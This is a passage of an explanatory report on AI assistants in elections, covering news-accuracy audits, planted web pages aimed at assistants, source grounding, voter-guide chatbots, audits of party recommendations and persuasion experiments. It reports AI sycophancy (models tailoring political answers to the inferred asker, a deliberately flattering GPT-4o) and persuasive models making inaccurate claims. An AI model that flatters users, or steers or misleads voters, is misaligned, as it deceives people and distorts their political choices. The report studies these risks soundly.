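Questions about current events have fewer fixed answers than questions about deadlines, so journalists have graded AI answers to them by editorial standards. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

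EBU (2025) announced that Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The headline figure needs breaking down by type of problem, because an answer that attributes a correct fact to the wrong newspaper fails the test but leaves the user with a true belief. However, the newspaper that reported the fact loses credit, and the user can't check the claim in the newspaper cited. The companion toolkit from BBC/EBU also lists refusals to answer legitimate news questions and answers that change with the wording of the prompt, including flattery.

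BBC/EBU found improvements since an earlier BBC study but cautioned against comparing the two directly, because the later one covered many more publishers. The assistants it tested are now more than a year old, and the progress on voting questions suggests current ones would do better. That progress is less informative about sourcing, which was still a weakness in the 2026 voting audits.

### Planted sources

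An assistant that searches the web can pick up material published for it to find. Publishing such material is called generative engine optimisation, the counterpart of search engine optimisation, which aims to get a page to the top of the search results. The campaign strategists who publish bullet points for chatbots are practising it. Isabel Linzer, an elections analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, says in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that people running malicious information operations do the same.

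AI assistants may give fuller answers about a party that presents its manifesto well in bullet points than about its rivals, as XYZ suspected of Spain's Socialists. Writing a manifesto this way is not dishonest. The greater danger is a data void, a subject with so little reliable material that a few planted pages can supply most of what an assistant finds.

De la Fuente and colleagues found no sign of successful planting. Government websites made up 60% of the citations in answers to ordinary voting questions and civic non-profits another 25%, and no assistant favoured partisan sources. The assistants also rejected about 90% of the false or misleading claims in the researchers' loaded questions, in both languages. But governments publish more about voting rules than about any other subject, and the loaded questions mostly concerned controversies that fact-checkers had already covered. The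 assistants did less well with vaguer claims, and five of the six failed to refute one about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

Candidates for lesser offices are a more likely target. States United found that assistants asked who was running relied heavily on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and almost never linked to the official filings. ChatGPT averaged 5.6 Wikipedia links per answer about governor's races. The Washington Post traced most of the false information in its voter guides to websites that AI had written. Perhaps nobody meant those pages to mislead voters, but they show how easily unreliable text gets into answers, and a campaign could write such pages on purpose. If an assistant wrote "according to her own campaign website", the user could at least discount the claim. A link at the end of the sentence helps less because many people never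 open it.

### Learning with an assistant or a search engine

People who rely on assistants that make this many mistakes might learn less than people who search for themselves. The British trial by Luettgau and colleagues tested this. The 1,147 participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. Each then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, using either a search engine or one of three assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The topics a participant had not researched served as a baseline, since any change in those ratings could not come from the research.

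People came to agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones on the topics they had researched. The effect was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The assistants and the search engine differed by 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13), and none of the three assistants stood out.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that assistants increase political knowledge as effectively as search, which is slightly stronger than their results support. They decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. To show equivalence, the whole interval for the difference would have to fall within that range, but it is more than twice as wide. The trial gives no reason to think that either method teaches more, though an advantage of about a third for one of them remains possible.

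The statements add some noise. "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables" counted as true, but renewables supply about half of Britain's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. A participant whose assistant explained the difference would have lost marks for a correct answer. This noise affects both groups, so it should not favour either, but it makes a real difference between them harder to detect.

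Participants who researched a topic moved towards progressive opinions on it and away from conservative ones. The shift was about the same whether they used an AI assistant or a search engine, so it does not by itself show that the assistants have a political slant.

A separate experiment with 1,711 people compared the flattering and persuasive versions of GPT-4o with GPT-4o under its ordinary instructions. The flattering version was given the user's opinions on the topic in advance and told to be as flattering as possible, treat the user as an expert and say what the user wanted to hear. The persuasive version was told to win the user over to an assigned side using only accurate information and logical arguments. Neither version detectably changed what people learned. The difference in belief in true and false statements was 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12, and the results for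 trust and political opinions were similar.

This result is reassuring about mild flattery during factual research, but the test was not severe. The persuasive assistant was forbidden to lie, so it had little opportunity to teach anyone a falsehood. The flattering assistant answered questions from people who had been told to research a topic, and people who ask for facts get some even from an assistant that flatters them. Results may differ for users who want agreement or who use an assistant built to persuade.

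Since the trial, assistants have gained web search, and search engines have started putting AI summaries above their results. Voters now often use an assistant and a search engine at once, and the audits suggest that the main risk has moved from invented facts to outdated and missing ones. The average can also hide differences between groups. Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

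### How source grounding works

One way to reduce errors is source grounding, which means making an assistant answer from a fixed set of documents instead of from its training alone. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The developer collects the documents, such as an official voter guide, and splits them into short passages.
2. A program converts each passage into a long list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
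3. When a user asks something, the program converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest.
4. The assistant receives the question together with those passages and an instruction to answer only from them.

When an assistant answers from a collection of documents chosen by its developer, the developer can update outdated rules by replacing a document. This also keeps out planted pages, since only the developer can add to the collection. Assistants that search the open web work similarly, but nobody has checked the collection they search.

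Grounding can fail at several points. If the assistant picks the wrong passages, it either has no answer or answers from memory. If a rule is in one passage and its exception in another, the assistant may get only the rule. It can also misread a passage that does contain the answer. De la Fuente and colleagues found that only a third of the answers without citations were complete. These answers probably came from models that had not searched. Among answers with citations, the number of sources had no clear link with accuracy. The two models that did best were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, and Gemini, which cited the most.

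Grounding also cannot make up for what the documents leave out. A bot that draws only on party platforms can report what a party promises, but not whether it kept its last promises, which is what one woman in the Leeds focus groups wanted from an app. Choosing the documents is an editorial decision that most users will never see.

### BallotBot

*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) compared an AI assistant grounded in California's official voter guide with the guide itself. Californians voted on ten statewide measures in November 2024, and the guide ran to 144 pages. BallotBot, built on a small OpenAI model, answered questions about three of the measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for drug and theft crimes. About four weeks before the vote, the researchers gave 1,463 voters either BallotBot or the relevant part of the guide in digital form. The voters then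 answered five questions, with access to their source throughout, and were paid 20 cents for each correct answer.

Both groups did equally well on basic questions, which the first page or two of the guide answers. On in-depth questions, whose answers lay deeper in the text, people with the guide got 75.7% right and people with BallotBot got 89.4% right, a medium effect of about half a standard deviation. BallotBot users also took about seven seconds less per in-depth question and were half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer. The audits lack a human comparison, which the guide group provides. Even with the official text in front of them and money at stake, people in that group missed about a quarter of the in-depth questions.

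However, about 35% of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions copied and pasted by users, so the scores on those questions reflect how well the bot answers as much as what the users understood. A week later, 1,169 participants took another quiz without their source, and both groups scored about 66%. The bot therefore helped people find answers but did not leave them better informed. That help is still of some use to a voter filling in a postal ballot, who can consult a phone or notes, but it is less useful to someone arguing with a neighbour about rent control.

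Only about one in seven participants in each group returned to their source that week, although everyone received a reminder with a link. Those who returned to BallotBot scored about nine points higher on the second quiz than those who did not. Those who returned to the guide gave better reasons for their vote, as rated by an AI model. Since people chose whether to return, those who did may have done better because they were more interested. If the pattern is real, a bot helps people pick up facts, while reading a text from start to finish does more to help them understand an argument.

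To gauge effort, the researchers also asked participants how much money they would want for answering one more question. Among those who had just seen their quiz score and knew little about the measure, BallotBot lowered the amount requested from 47 cents to about 41 cents. It made no difference for participants who knew more or had not seen their score. The assistant therefore seemed to help most where conversion factors were worst, but only once people had evidence that it worked for them.

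When participants could look up a question of their own, BallotBot users spent 80% longer on it, which Ash and colleagues interpret as a sign of curiosity. But these users were no more likely to find the answer, and the researchers had counted spending less time on the quiz as an advantage. Clearer evidence of curiosity is that 11.6% of BallotBot users clicked through to another ballot measure, compared with 6.8% of the guide group. Using the bot had no detectable effect on whether people said they had voted, though about 38% of participants had dropped out by then. The estimates of how people voted are too imprecise to rule out an effect.

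BallotBot answered 746 of the 6,805 messages it received, or about 11%, by saying it could not find the information. Some users will find that annoying, but a grounded assistant should respond this way when its documents don't contain the answer.

### Other purpose-built tools

A team at Stanford built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a non-partisan online encyclopedia of US elections. Before the 2024 election, the team compared 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas who used either the guide or their preferred source of election information. Comparing the guide with sources people would have used anyway is more realistic than comparing it with a fixed text. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, users of the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility to the other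 party, and their chosen candidates matched their policy preferences better.

The last result comes closest to showing that people learned something useful, because matching one's views to a candidate requires knowing the candidate's positions or getting them from someone who does. The ratings are weaker evidence, because users can't judge the accuracy of facts they didn't already know. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey, 87% of Britons who had asked chatbots about politics thought the answers accurate. In the same year, American officials rated half of the models' answers inaccurate, though the questions differed. The abstract of *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) also reports perceptions and intentions, and intentions are easier to raise than turnout.

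Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues at Columbia University built a bot that asks people about their priorities and discusses where the parties stand, drawing on party platforms, speeches and voter guides. They tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who identified with no party (Macdonald, 2026). Participants' knowledge of party positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and by about 4 points on other issues. This suits a voter with one overriding concern but leaves gaps in knowledge of other issues.

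Party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports in its abstract that party evaluations hardly changed either. Sevi suspects that polarised American politics put young people off attaching themselves to a party, and expects that Canadians might react differently. The small effect on preferences also counts in the bot's favour, because a tool that taught people about both parties but moved them all towards one would raise the suspicion of hidden steering. But if preferences stayed the same because participants found both parties equally unappealing, more knowledge will not make them feel that their vote makes a difference.

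Dutch researchers added a chatbot to a voting advice application, a tool that compares a user's answers to policy statements with the positions of parties. Users could ask the chatbot what a statement meant. *In pursuit of informed voters* (2026) reports an experiment in which 93 students used the tool with or without the chatbot during the 2023 Dutch election. Those with the chatbot gave fewer neutral or "no opinion" answers and felt that they knew more, but they did no better on factual questions. A field study with a more varied group of 144 participants gave similar results.

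Rafael Batista feared that chatbots would make people feel informed without being informed. The studies were too small to show whether they do. Comparing two groups of about 46 people can reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.58 standard deviations, by the formula that gave the Benin trial's sensitivity. The first study had about a one-in-three chance of missing an effect on knowledge as large as BallotBot's. BallotBot also had the opposite effect on confidence, perhaps because its users had the bot open while they answered, and their answers were mostly right.

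A third Dutch study with 159 people compared the chatbot with a plain version in which users could click for background information. People asked for information more often in the plain version and rated both tools about equally. Showing a prewritten paragraph at the click of a button costs almost nothing, introduces no mistakes beyond the writer's own, and doesn't require people to think of a question.

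### Who would use such a tool unprompted

In most of these studies, researchers chose the participants and the task, and often the topic too. Luettgau and colleagues recruited paid participants through an online platform, gave them national issues to research, and tested them immediately after a session of less than 20 minutes. Assistants have the most text to draw on for national issues, but voters' ballots also include county offices, about which assistants have the least information. The finding that people learn as much from assistants as from search engines might therefore not hold for the questions on which voters have the fewest other sources.

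People in an experiment also do not decide whether to look anything up. In the first Dutch study, users consulted the chatbot in only about 45% of cases even though it was on their screen. An October 2026 Pew survey cited by Wilkins found that 8% of US voters had used a chatbot for election information. The Stanford team notes that people with little political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, undecided voters were less likely than committed ones to say they would seek information through any of the channels listed. There is little reason to think a better chatbot alone would change this.

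Placing an assistant where people already go may work better. During the 2021 Dutch election, people consulted the country's two most popular voting advice applications more than 10 million times, according to *I Need a CAVAA*, so an assistant's explanations there would reach many people who would never open a separate app. Such tools still tend to attract people who follow politics, so Sevi plans to take her bot into Canadian high schools, where it would also reach students who aren't interested in politics.

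Studies of voluntary use would help, and a few exist. Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, offered a voting advice chatbot to 331 people before the 2024 European election and studied their conversations and interviews. This approach can show what people want to know when they choose their own questions, but not how much they would have learned without the chatbot. The Stanford team plans to combine the methods by testing VoteMate, a non-profit's assistant that works alongside a voter's ballot, against the other tools voters use, and by auditing its accuracy and neutrality alongside those of the leading general assistants.

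## Voting advice from AI assistants

Voting advice applications have helped voters choose a party since the 1980s, when they were still paper questionnaires. Zhu and colleagues report that people used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education runs, 14.8 million times before the 2024 European election. Some voters now ask an AI assistant instead. A voting advice application uses a formula to match a voter's opinions to a party, so its recommendation is much easier to trace than an assistant's.

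### How a voting advice application computes a match

The user responds to a list of policy statements, for example on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The application already holds each party's answers to the same statements, and it measures how far apart the two sets are:

agreement = 1 − (weighted sum of distances between the user's and the party's answers) ÷ (largest possible sum)

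A distance is the gap between two answers on the scale, and a weight sets how much a statement counts. Identical answers give an agreement of 1, and answers at opposite ends of the scale on every statement give 0. Here is a user with four statements and two parties:

| Statement | User | Party A | Party B | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
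| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If every statement counts equally, the distances add up to 2 for party A and 4 for party B. The largest possible sum is 16, because the answers to each of the four statements can differ by at most 4. Party A scores 1 − 2/16 = 0.875 and party B scores 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, so the application ranks party A first.

Now suppose the user cares most about statements 1 and 3, and the application counts them three times. A's two small disagreements fall on those statements, so its weighted sum rises to 6, while B's stays at 4. The largest possible sum becomes 32. A's score drops to 0.8125 and B's rises to 0.875, so the advice switches from A to B even though the user's opinions have not changed.

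How distance is measured also matters. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), a study of Swiss politics, squares the gaps, so that one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones. With squared gaps, party A keeps its lead in the example even after the tripling, by 0.953 to 0.938. The right method depends on the voter, since squaring suits people who could never support a party after one serious disagreement but not those who add up small annoyances.

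Voting advice applications usually publish which issues they include, how much weight each issue gets and where they place each party, so a party or a journalist can dispute these choices. An AI assistant that recommends a party also makes these choices but does not state them, and the user has no calculation to check.

### How an assistant arrives at a recommendation

Assistants normally write voting advice as they write any other answer, from patterns in their training text, the pages a search finds and the conversation so far, rather than by a calculation of this kind. The reasons an assistant gives often sound like a comparison of issues, but they may not be why it named a particular party or candidate.

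An AI assistant's voting advice can still come close to the result of a matching formula. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) used survey data from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. The survey recorded their opinions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. Atkinson and Saproza asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to name the party each person should vote for. They also computed a weighted match from the same answers, taking the parties' positions from a survey of political scientists. Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of people.

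Most of Gemini's other choices were a different party from the same political camp as the formula's match. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of people, compared with about 20% under the formula, and most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. On the left, Gemini recommended Die Linke to under 2% of people, compared with 5% under the formula, and most of the difference went to the Social Democrats.

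Web search can also concentrate recommendations on one party. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during Japan's general election in February. Policy positions shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender and region shifted them by at most 7, which is what one would want from an adviser. But all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning profiles, although other parties held similar positions.

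Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that the researchers link the recommendations to the news sources the models could read. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, Akahata, on an open website, whereas Japan's main news organisations block AI companies' programs from reading theirs, mostly over copyright. The party's pages were among the sources the models cited most, and the models treated Akahata as ordinary journalism. Citation counts do not prove that the pages caused the recommendations, but such an effect would explain why this party gained recommendations and parties with similar positions did not.

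Asking again can also change the answer, partly because assistants choose their words with some randomness. Even with that randomness switched off, repeated queries can produce different outputs, with accuracy varying by up to 15% between runs, according to research cited in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026). The provider may also change the model, system prompt or search behind a chat window without notice. When two parties are nearly tied, as A and B are in the squared version of the example, a small variation is enough to reverse their order.

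The user's wording works roughly like the weights in the formula. Someone who writes two paragraphs about rents and half a sentence about defence has weighted housing heavily, whether or not she meant to. The language she writes in can also affect the answer. Barmettler put 48 real Swiss referendums to leading models in the country's four national languages. GPT-5.4 was consistent across the languages on 98% of them, and a model from the French company Mistral on 50%.

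An assistant's advice may also depend on what it already knows about the user. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini only numbers about strangers, but they note that real users will ask from accounts that contain many earlier conversations. Even a small cue about the user can have a large effect. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put opinion questions to six models. On the 500 questions that divide Americans most by party, the models answered more like Democrats than like Republicans 70–77% of the time. When a single sentence introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%.

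Voting advice should adapt to the user, so a shift like this is not always a fault. It is a fault when the assistant relies on a political label instead of the user's opinions. A conservative who wants higher social spending could then get advice suited to a typical conservative.

Some users recognize that an assistant may tell them what they want to hear. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* describes a man who suspected this of ChatGPT, which he regards as a "buddy", and asked it to advise him as a neutral third party would. He could not know whether this helped, but he also went to hear the party leaders speak in the street.

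### Audits of party recommendations

Researchers usually audit voting advice by inventing voters whose opinions exactly match one party's, so that they know the right answer. They then check whether the assistant recommends that party.

The Dutch data protection authority tested AI voting advice before the general election of 29 October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, and compared their advice with the results of two established Dutch voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. In over 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot the share was over 80%, according to the authority's press release *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). With 15 parties and the same number of profiles for each, a tool that matched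 every profile to its own party would have put one of these two first in about 13% of cases.

DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV alone got 30%. The farmers' party BBB and the Christian Democratic CDA almost never came first, even for profiles that matched them exactly. In Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025), project manager Joost van der Burgt explained that a language model tends to pick the party that looks like a safe choice for a given end of the spectrum. That fits the chatbots' two winners, which led the polls, but not JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage that the chatbots also named surprisingly often.

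Hungary offers a harder test, because its strongest opposition party was new. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a Berlin-based rights group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, three weeks before the parliamentary election. It built five belief profiles, one for each party with a national list, from the questionnaire of the Hungarian application Voksmonitor. Researchers submitted each profile ten times to each assistant with the question "Who should I vote for?" and ten more times with a request for percentage matches, which makes 200 answers. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the preliminary report, covers the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza:

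| Profile and result (direct question) | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz profile: Fidesz named as the closest party | 50% | 100% |
| Tisza profile: Tisza named as the closest party | 0% | 10% |
| Tisza profile: Tisza mentioned at all | 20% | 70% |

Each percentage is based on ten runs, so even if ChatGPT would really name Tisza one time in five, ten runs would still produce a zero about one time in ten. But the gap between the two parties is too wide to be due to chance. Gemini mentioned Tisza in most of its answers to the Tisza profile but seldom connected the party with its own positions, perhaps because less text about those positions existed. Half of ChatGPT's answers to this profile pointed to the Democratic Coalition, a small party that polls gave no real chance of entering parliament, so a Tisza supporter who followed the advice would probably have wasted their vote.

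The match percentages were also inconsistent. Given the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialist party at 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another. Both assistants often began by saying they could not tell anyone how to vote, then analysed the parties in a way that pointed towards some of them. Liberties suspects that the opening caveat makes the rest more believable. This is plausible, but the audit involved no human users, so it could not test the idea.

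GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice* reports that 96% of answers in the full study mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot. Tisza later won a two-thirds majority, so the errors evidently did not decide this election. Simon, in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, written for Liberties, worries about the effect of such errors on a closer one.

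The mistakes look similar across these countries. The assistants usually identify the voter's side of politics correctly but then favour one party on that side. This would rarely matter in a general election between two American parties, but in a primary or a 15-party system, voters mostly have to choose within a camp.

### What a model's measured leaning shows

Many researchers have looked for political bias by having AI models fill in a questionnaire. In February and March 2026, a Danish team did this and also audited the advice models give, using models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. According to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release, the models responded to statements from the tests that Danish news media offer voters, and the team placed the answers on two dimensions, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. All the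 models came out in the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

The researchers then built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each should choose. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. If the models' own leanings had carried over into their advice, the Social Democrats and The Alternative should have gained instead. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. This could be a sign of left-wing bias, since all three are on the right, but Liberal Alliance may have absorbed their voters, as the PVV did in the Dutch test.

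The German results support the same conclusion. Earlier versions of Gemini, like most other models, lean left on questionnaires, but Gemini recommended a far-right party too often. In Japan, when the profiles contained no policy views, three of the five models mostly recommended the governing conservative party.

A model's apparent political leaning also depends on the test. Barmettler put the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models were clustered to the left of parliament's centre. Leading models then voted yes or no on the 48 referendums, using the government's official summaries. They mostly agreed with centrist and centre-right parties, and a model's position on Smartvote did not predict its votes. Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral's model on 83%, whether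 the proposals were progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than ideology.

The referendums took place between 2021 and 2026, so the models may have learned some of the results in training. GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 47 of the 48 votes. Knowing the results would pull a model towards the centre for reasons unrelated to its politics, so the contrast with Smartvote is probably somewhat overstated.

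Törnberg and Schimmel give another reason to doubt the questionnaires. When they asked the models who was probably putting the questions to them, 94% of the answers named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Part of the measured leaning may therefore come from the models giving the answers they think the questioner wants.

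The leaning does show what a model tends to answer when it has no information about the user, as when someone opens a new chat and asks whether a ballot measure is a good idea. It is weak evidence of the advice a user gets after describing her views, which only an audit with voter profiles can measure.

### The case for and against

The best argument for letting assistants give voting advice is that some people would otherwise get none. Voting advice applications mostly attract people who already follow politics, while assistants are on many more people's phones and answer in plain language. Following Gemini's advice would have moved just over half of the German voters closer to their chosen party on the three issues and about 12% further away, and made no difference to about a third. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the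 most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

These gains are probably overstated, because voters care about more than the three issues in the survey. The largest gains went to people who had voted for Die Linke or BSW, two parties that Gemini hardly ever recommended. These voters probably gained most because the three issues left out much of what had attracted them to those parties. The American poll of May 2026 also suggested that the people who stand to gain most may never ask an AI assistant for voting advice.

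Interviews show a different benefit. Zhu and colleagues let people discuss the parties with a chatbot before working through ten policy statements with it, and later interviewed ten of them. One had found Wahl-O-Mat's explanations "a wall of text", and another had only ever looked at its percentages. Interviewees liked being able to ask what a term meant or how two parties differed and get a one-sentence answer. One said the conversation made her think about why she was for or against something, which clicking a button had never done.

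In the survey, participants without a degree had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge as those with a master's. These gains were self-reported, and 88% of participants had already used the voting advice tool Wahl-O-Mat, compared with about 37% of German voters.

Opponents first object that chatbots are opaque. Stephanie Brandl, who led the Danish study, argues that nobody can see why a chatbot recommends a party or what data its answer rests on, so users cannot examine it critically. Defenders can reply that few people read a voting advice application's method either, but those few include journalists and the parties, which have every reason to complain if the tool gets their position wrong. In the Hungarian audit, nobody could have shown that ChatGPT was wrong about Tisza without Voksmonitor's published positions to compare its answers with.

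Inconsistent answers make the problem worse, because a user who asks only once cannot tell that asking again would produce a different party. An adviser who admitted to being undecided between two parties would be more useful than one who confidently recommended a different party each time.

The last objection concerns scale, because everyone who uses an assistant is exposed to the same errors. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), from the research consortium behind the Dutch survey, estimates that 1.8 million people could turn to a chatbot for election advice. That figure applies the survey's one in ten to the whole population, including children. Among the roughly 13 million eligible voters it would be 1.3 million, many of whom would only ask about an issue. But if one in twenty of those 1.3 million switched to the same wrongly recommended party, that party would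 gain 65,000 votes, close to the number needed for a seat in the Dutch parliament.

Like AI assistants, voting advice applications can pass the same error to millions of users. But outsiders can find an error in a voting advice application, and its makers can correct it before election day.

The value of this advice depends on the alternative. Gemini's recommendations helped far more Germans than they harmed compared with no advice, at least on the three issues, but they were worse than the formula's for 32% of people. An assistant is therefore easiest to defend for a voter like Ruth, who has nobody to ask and no application in her language. But assistants' knowledge of politics is likely to be weakest in such places. In a follow-up before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the data protection authority found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national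 ones (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*).

### Conditions for acceptable advice

Some critics want assistants to refuse to give voting advice. Van der Burgt compares it with instructions for improvised weapons, which chatbots already decline to give, and Brazil's electoral court has banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Erikson considers a ban excessive because it also removes the help assistants can give voters. Simon argues that providers should give no personalised voting advice until it meets high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability, and that until then they should send users to official sites and trusted voting advice tools. Simon does not put numbers on these standards, but the audits suggest that, at a minimum, an assistant given a party's own positions should name that party, and do so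 again when the test is repeated.

Better information about the parties would help with the first requirement. Michel Schimpf's Wahl.chat, which went online before Germany's 2025 election, bases its answers on party manifestos, attributes positions to the parties rather than presenting them as fact, and tells the user when a party has not addressed a point. Miyazaki and Hall want election commissions to publish all parties' positions in a common machine-readable format. In Japan, this would have given the models a source other than one party's newspaper. However, a government standing for re-election should not write the entries.

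Consistency is easier to achieve if the language model does not do the matching. An assistant could explain the statements, ask for the user's opinions and pass the answers to a published formula, which always returns the same result for the same answers. It could then show the weights and let the user change them. In the worked example, seeing that party B overtakes party A once two issues count triple would teach a user something about her own priorities that a recommendation alone would not.

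Zhu and colleagues propose that the chatbot ask "why" questions, offer counterarguments and cite its sources, and that outsiders oversee and test it. Some participants had noticed the chatbot echoing their opinions. One had accepted its recommendations at face value until the interviewer mentioned possible errors. Jianlong Zhu advises voters to ask assistants about the parties instead of asking for a recommendation. Erikson also proposes disclosing any political advertising that shapes an answer.

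Each of these conditions makes the conversation longer, and people choose an assistant over a questionnaire mainly because it is easier. Only 39% of participants in the German chatbot study answered all ten statements, even though they were paid. A tool could help by showing a provisional ranking after a few answers, along with the issues most likely to change it, so that people who stop early know how unsettled the result is.

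## Persuasion by AI assistants

An assistant that names the wrong party has made a mistake. An assistant could also favour a side on purpose, because its maker, a campaign or whoever wrote its system prompt wants it to. How far this could shift public opinion depends on two factors:

average shift across all users = share who have a persuasive conversation × shift among those who have one

Suppose one conversation moves people 10 points on a 100-point scale of support for a policy, but only 3 in 100 users have such a conversation. The average shift across all users is 0.3 points. A passing remark that moves people 1 point but reaches half of all users produces a larger average shift, 0.5 points.

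Nearly all experiments pay people to discuss politics with an assistant. They therefore measure well how much such a conversation persuades people, but not how likely people are to have one without being paid.

### What one conversation does to voters

Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each participant to talk with a model that argued for one of the two. The model was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the other person's views, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. After about six minutes of conversation, the pro-Harris model had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump model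 moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, the co-author Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland. These shifts are roughly four times the effect of video adverts in experiments during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

A shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of Trump voters changed sides, because someone who moves from 5 to 9 on the scale still votes for Trump.

The effect was larger in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, at about 10 points according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Scientific American reports that the largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Americans had had years to form opinions about Trump, but few had thought much about psychedelics. This suggests that assistants persuade people most when their opinions are least settled.

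The models were less persuasive when they could not use evidence. Those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know", which instructing them to be truthful does not remove. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas users of an assistant with a hidden slant would not.

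### Facts, and what they cost in accuracy

The largest study of what makes an assistant persuasive is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults each rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Because the researchers varied the models and their instructions at random, they could estimate what each change added:

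| Change | Added shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

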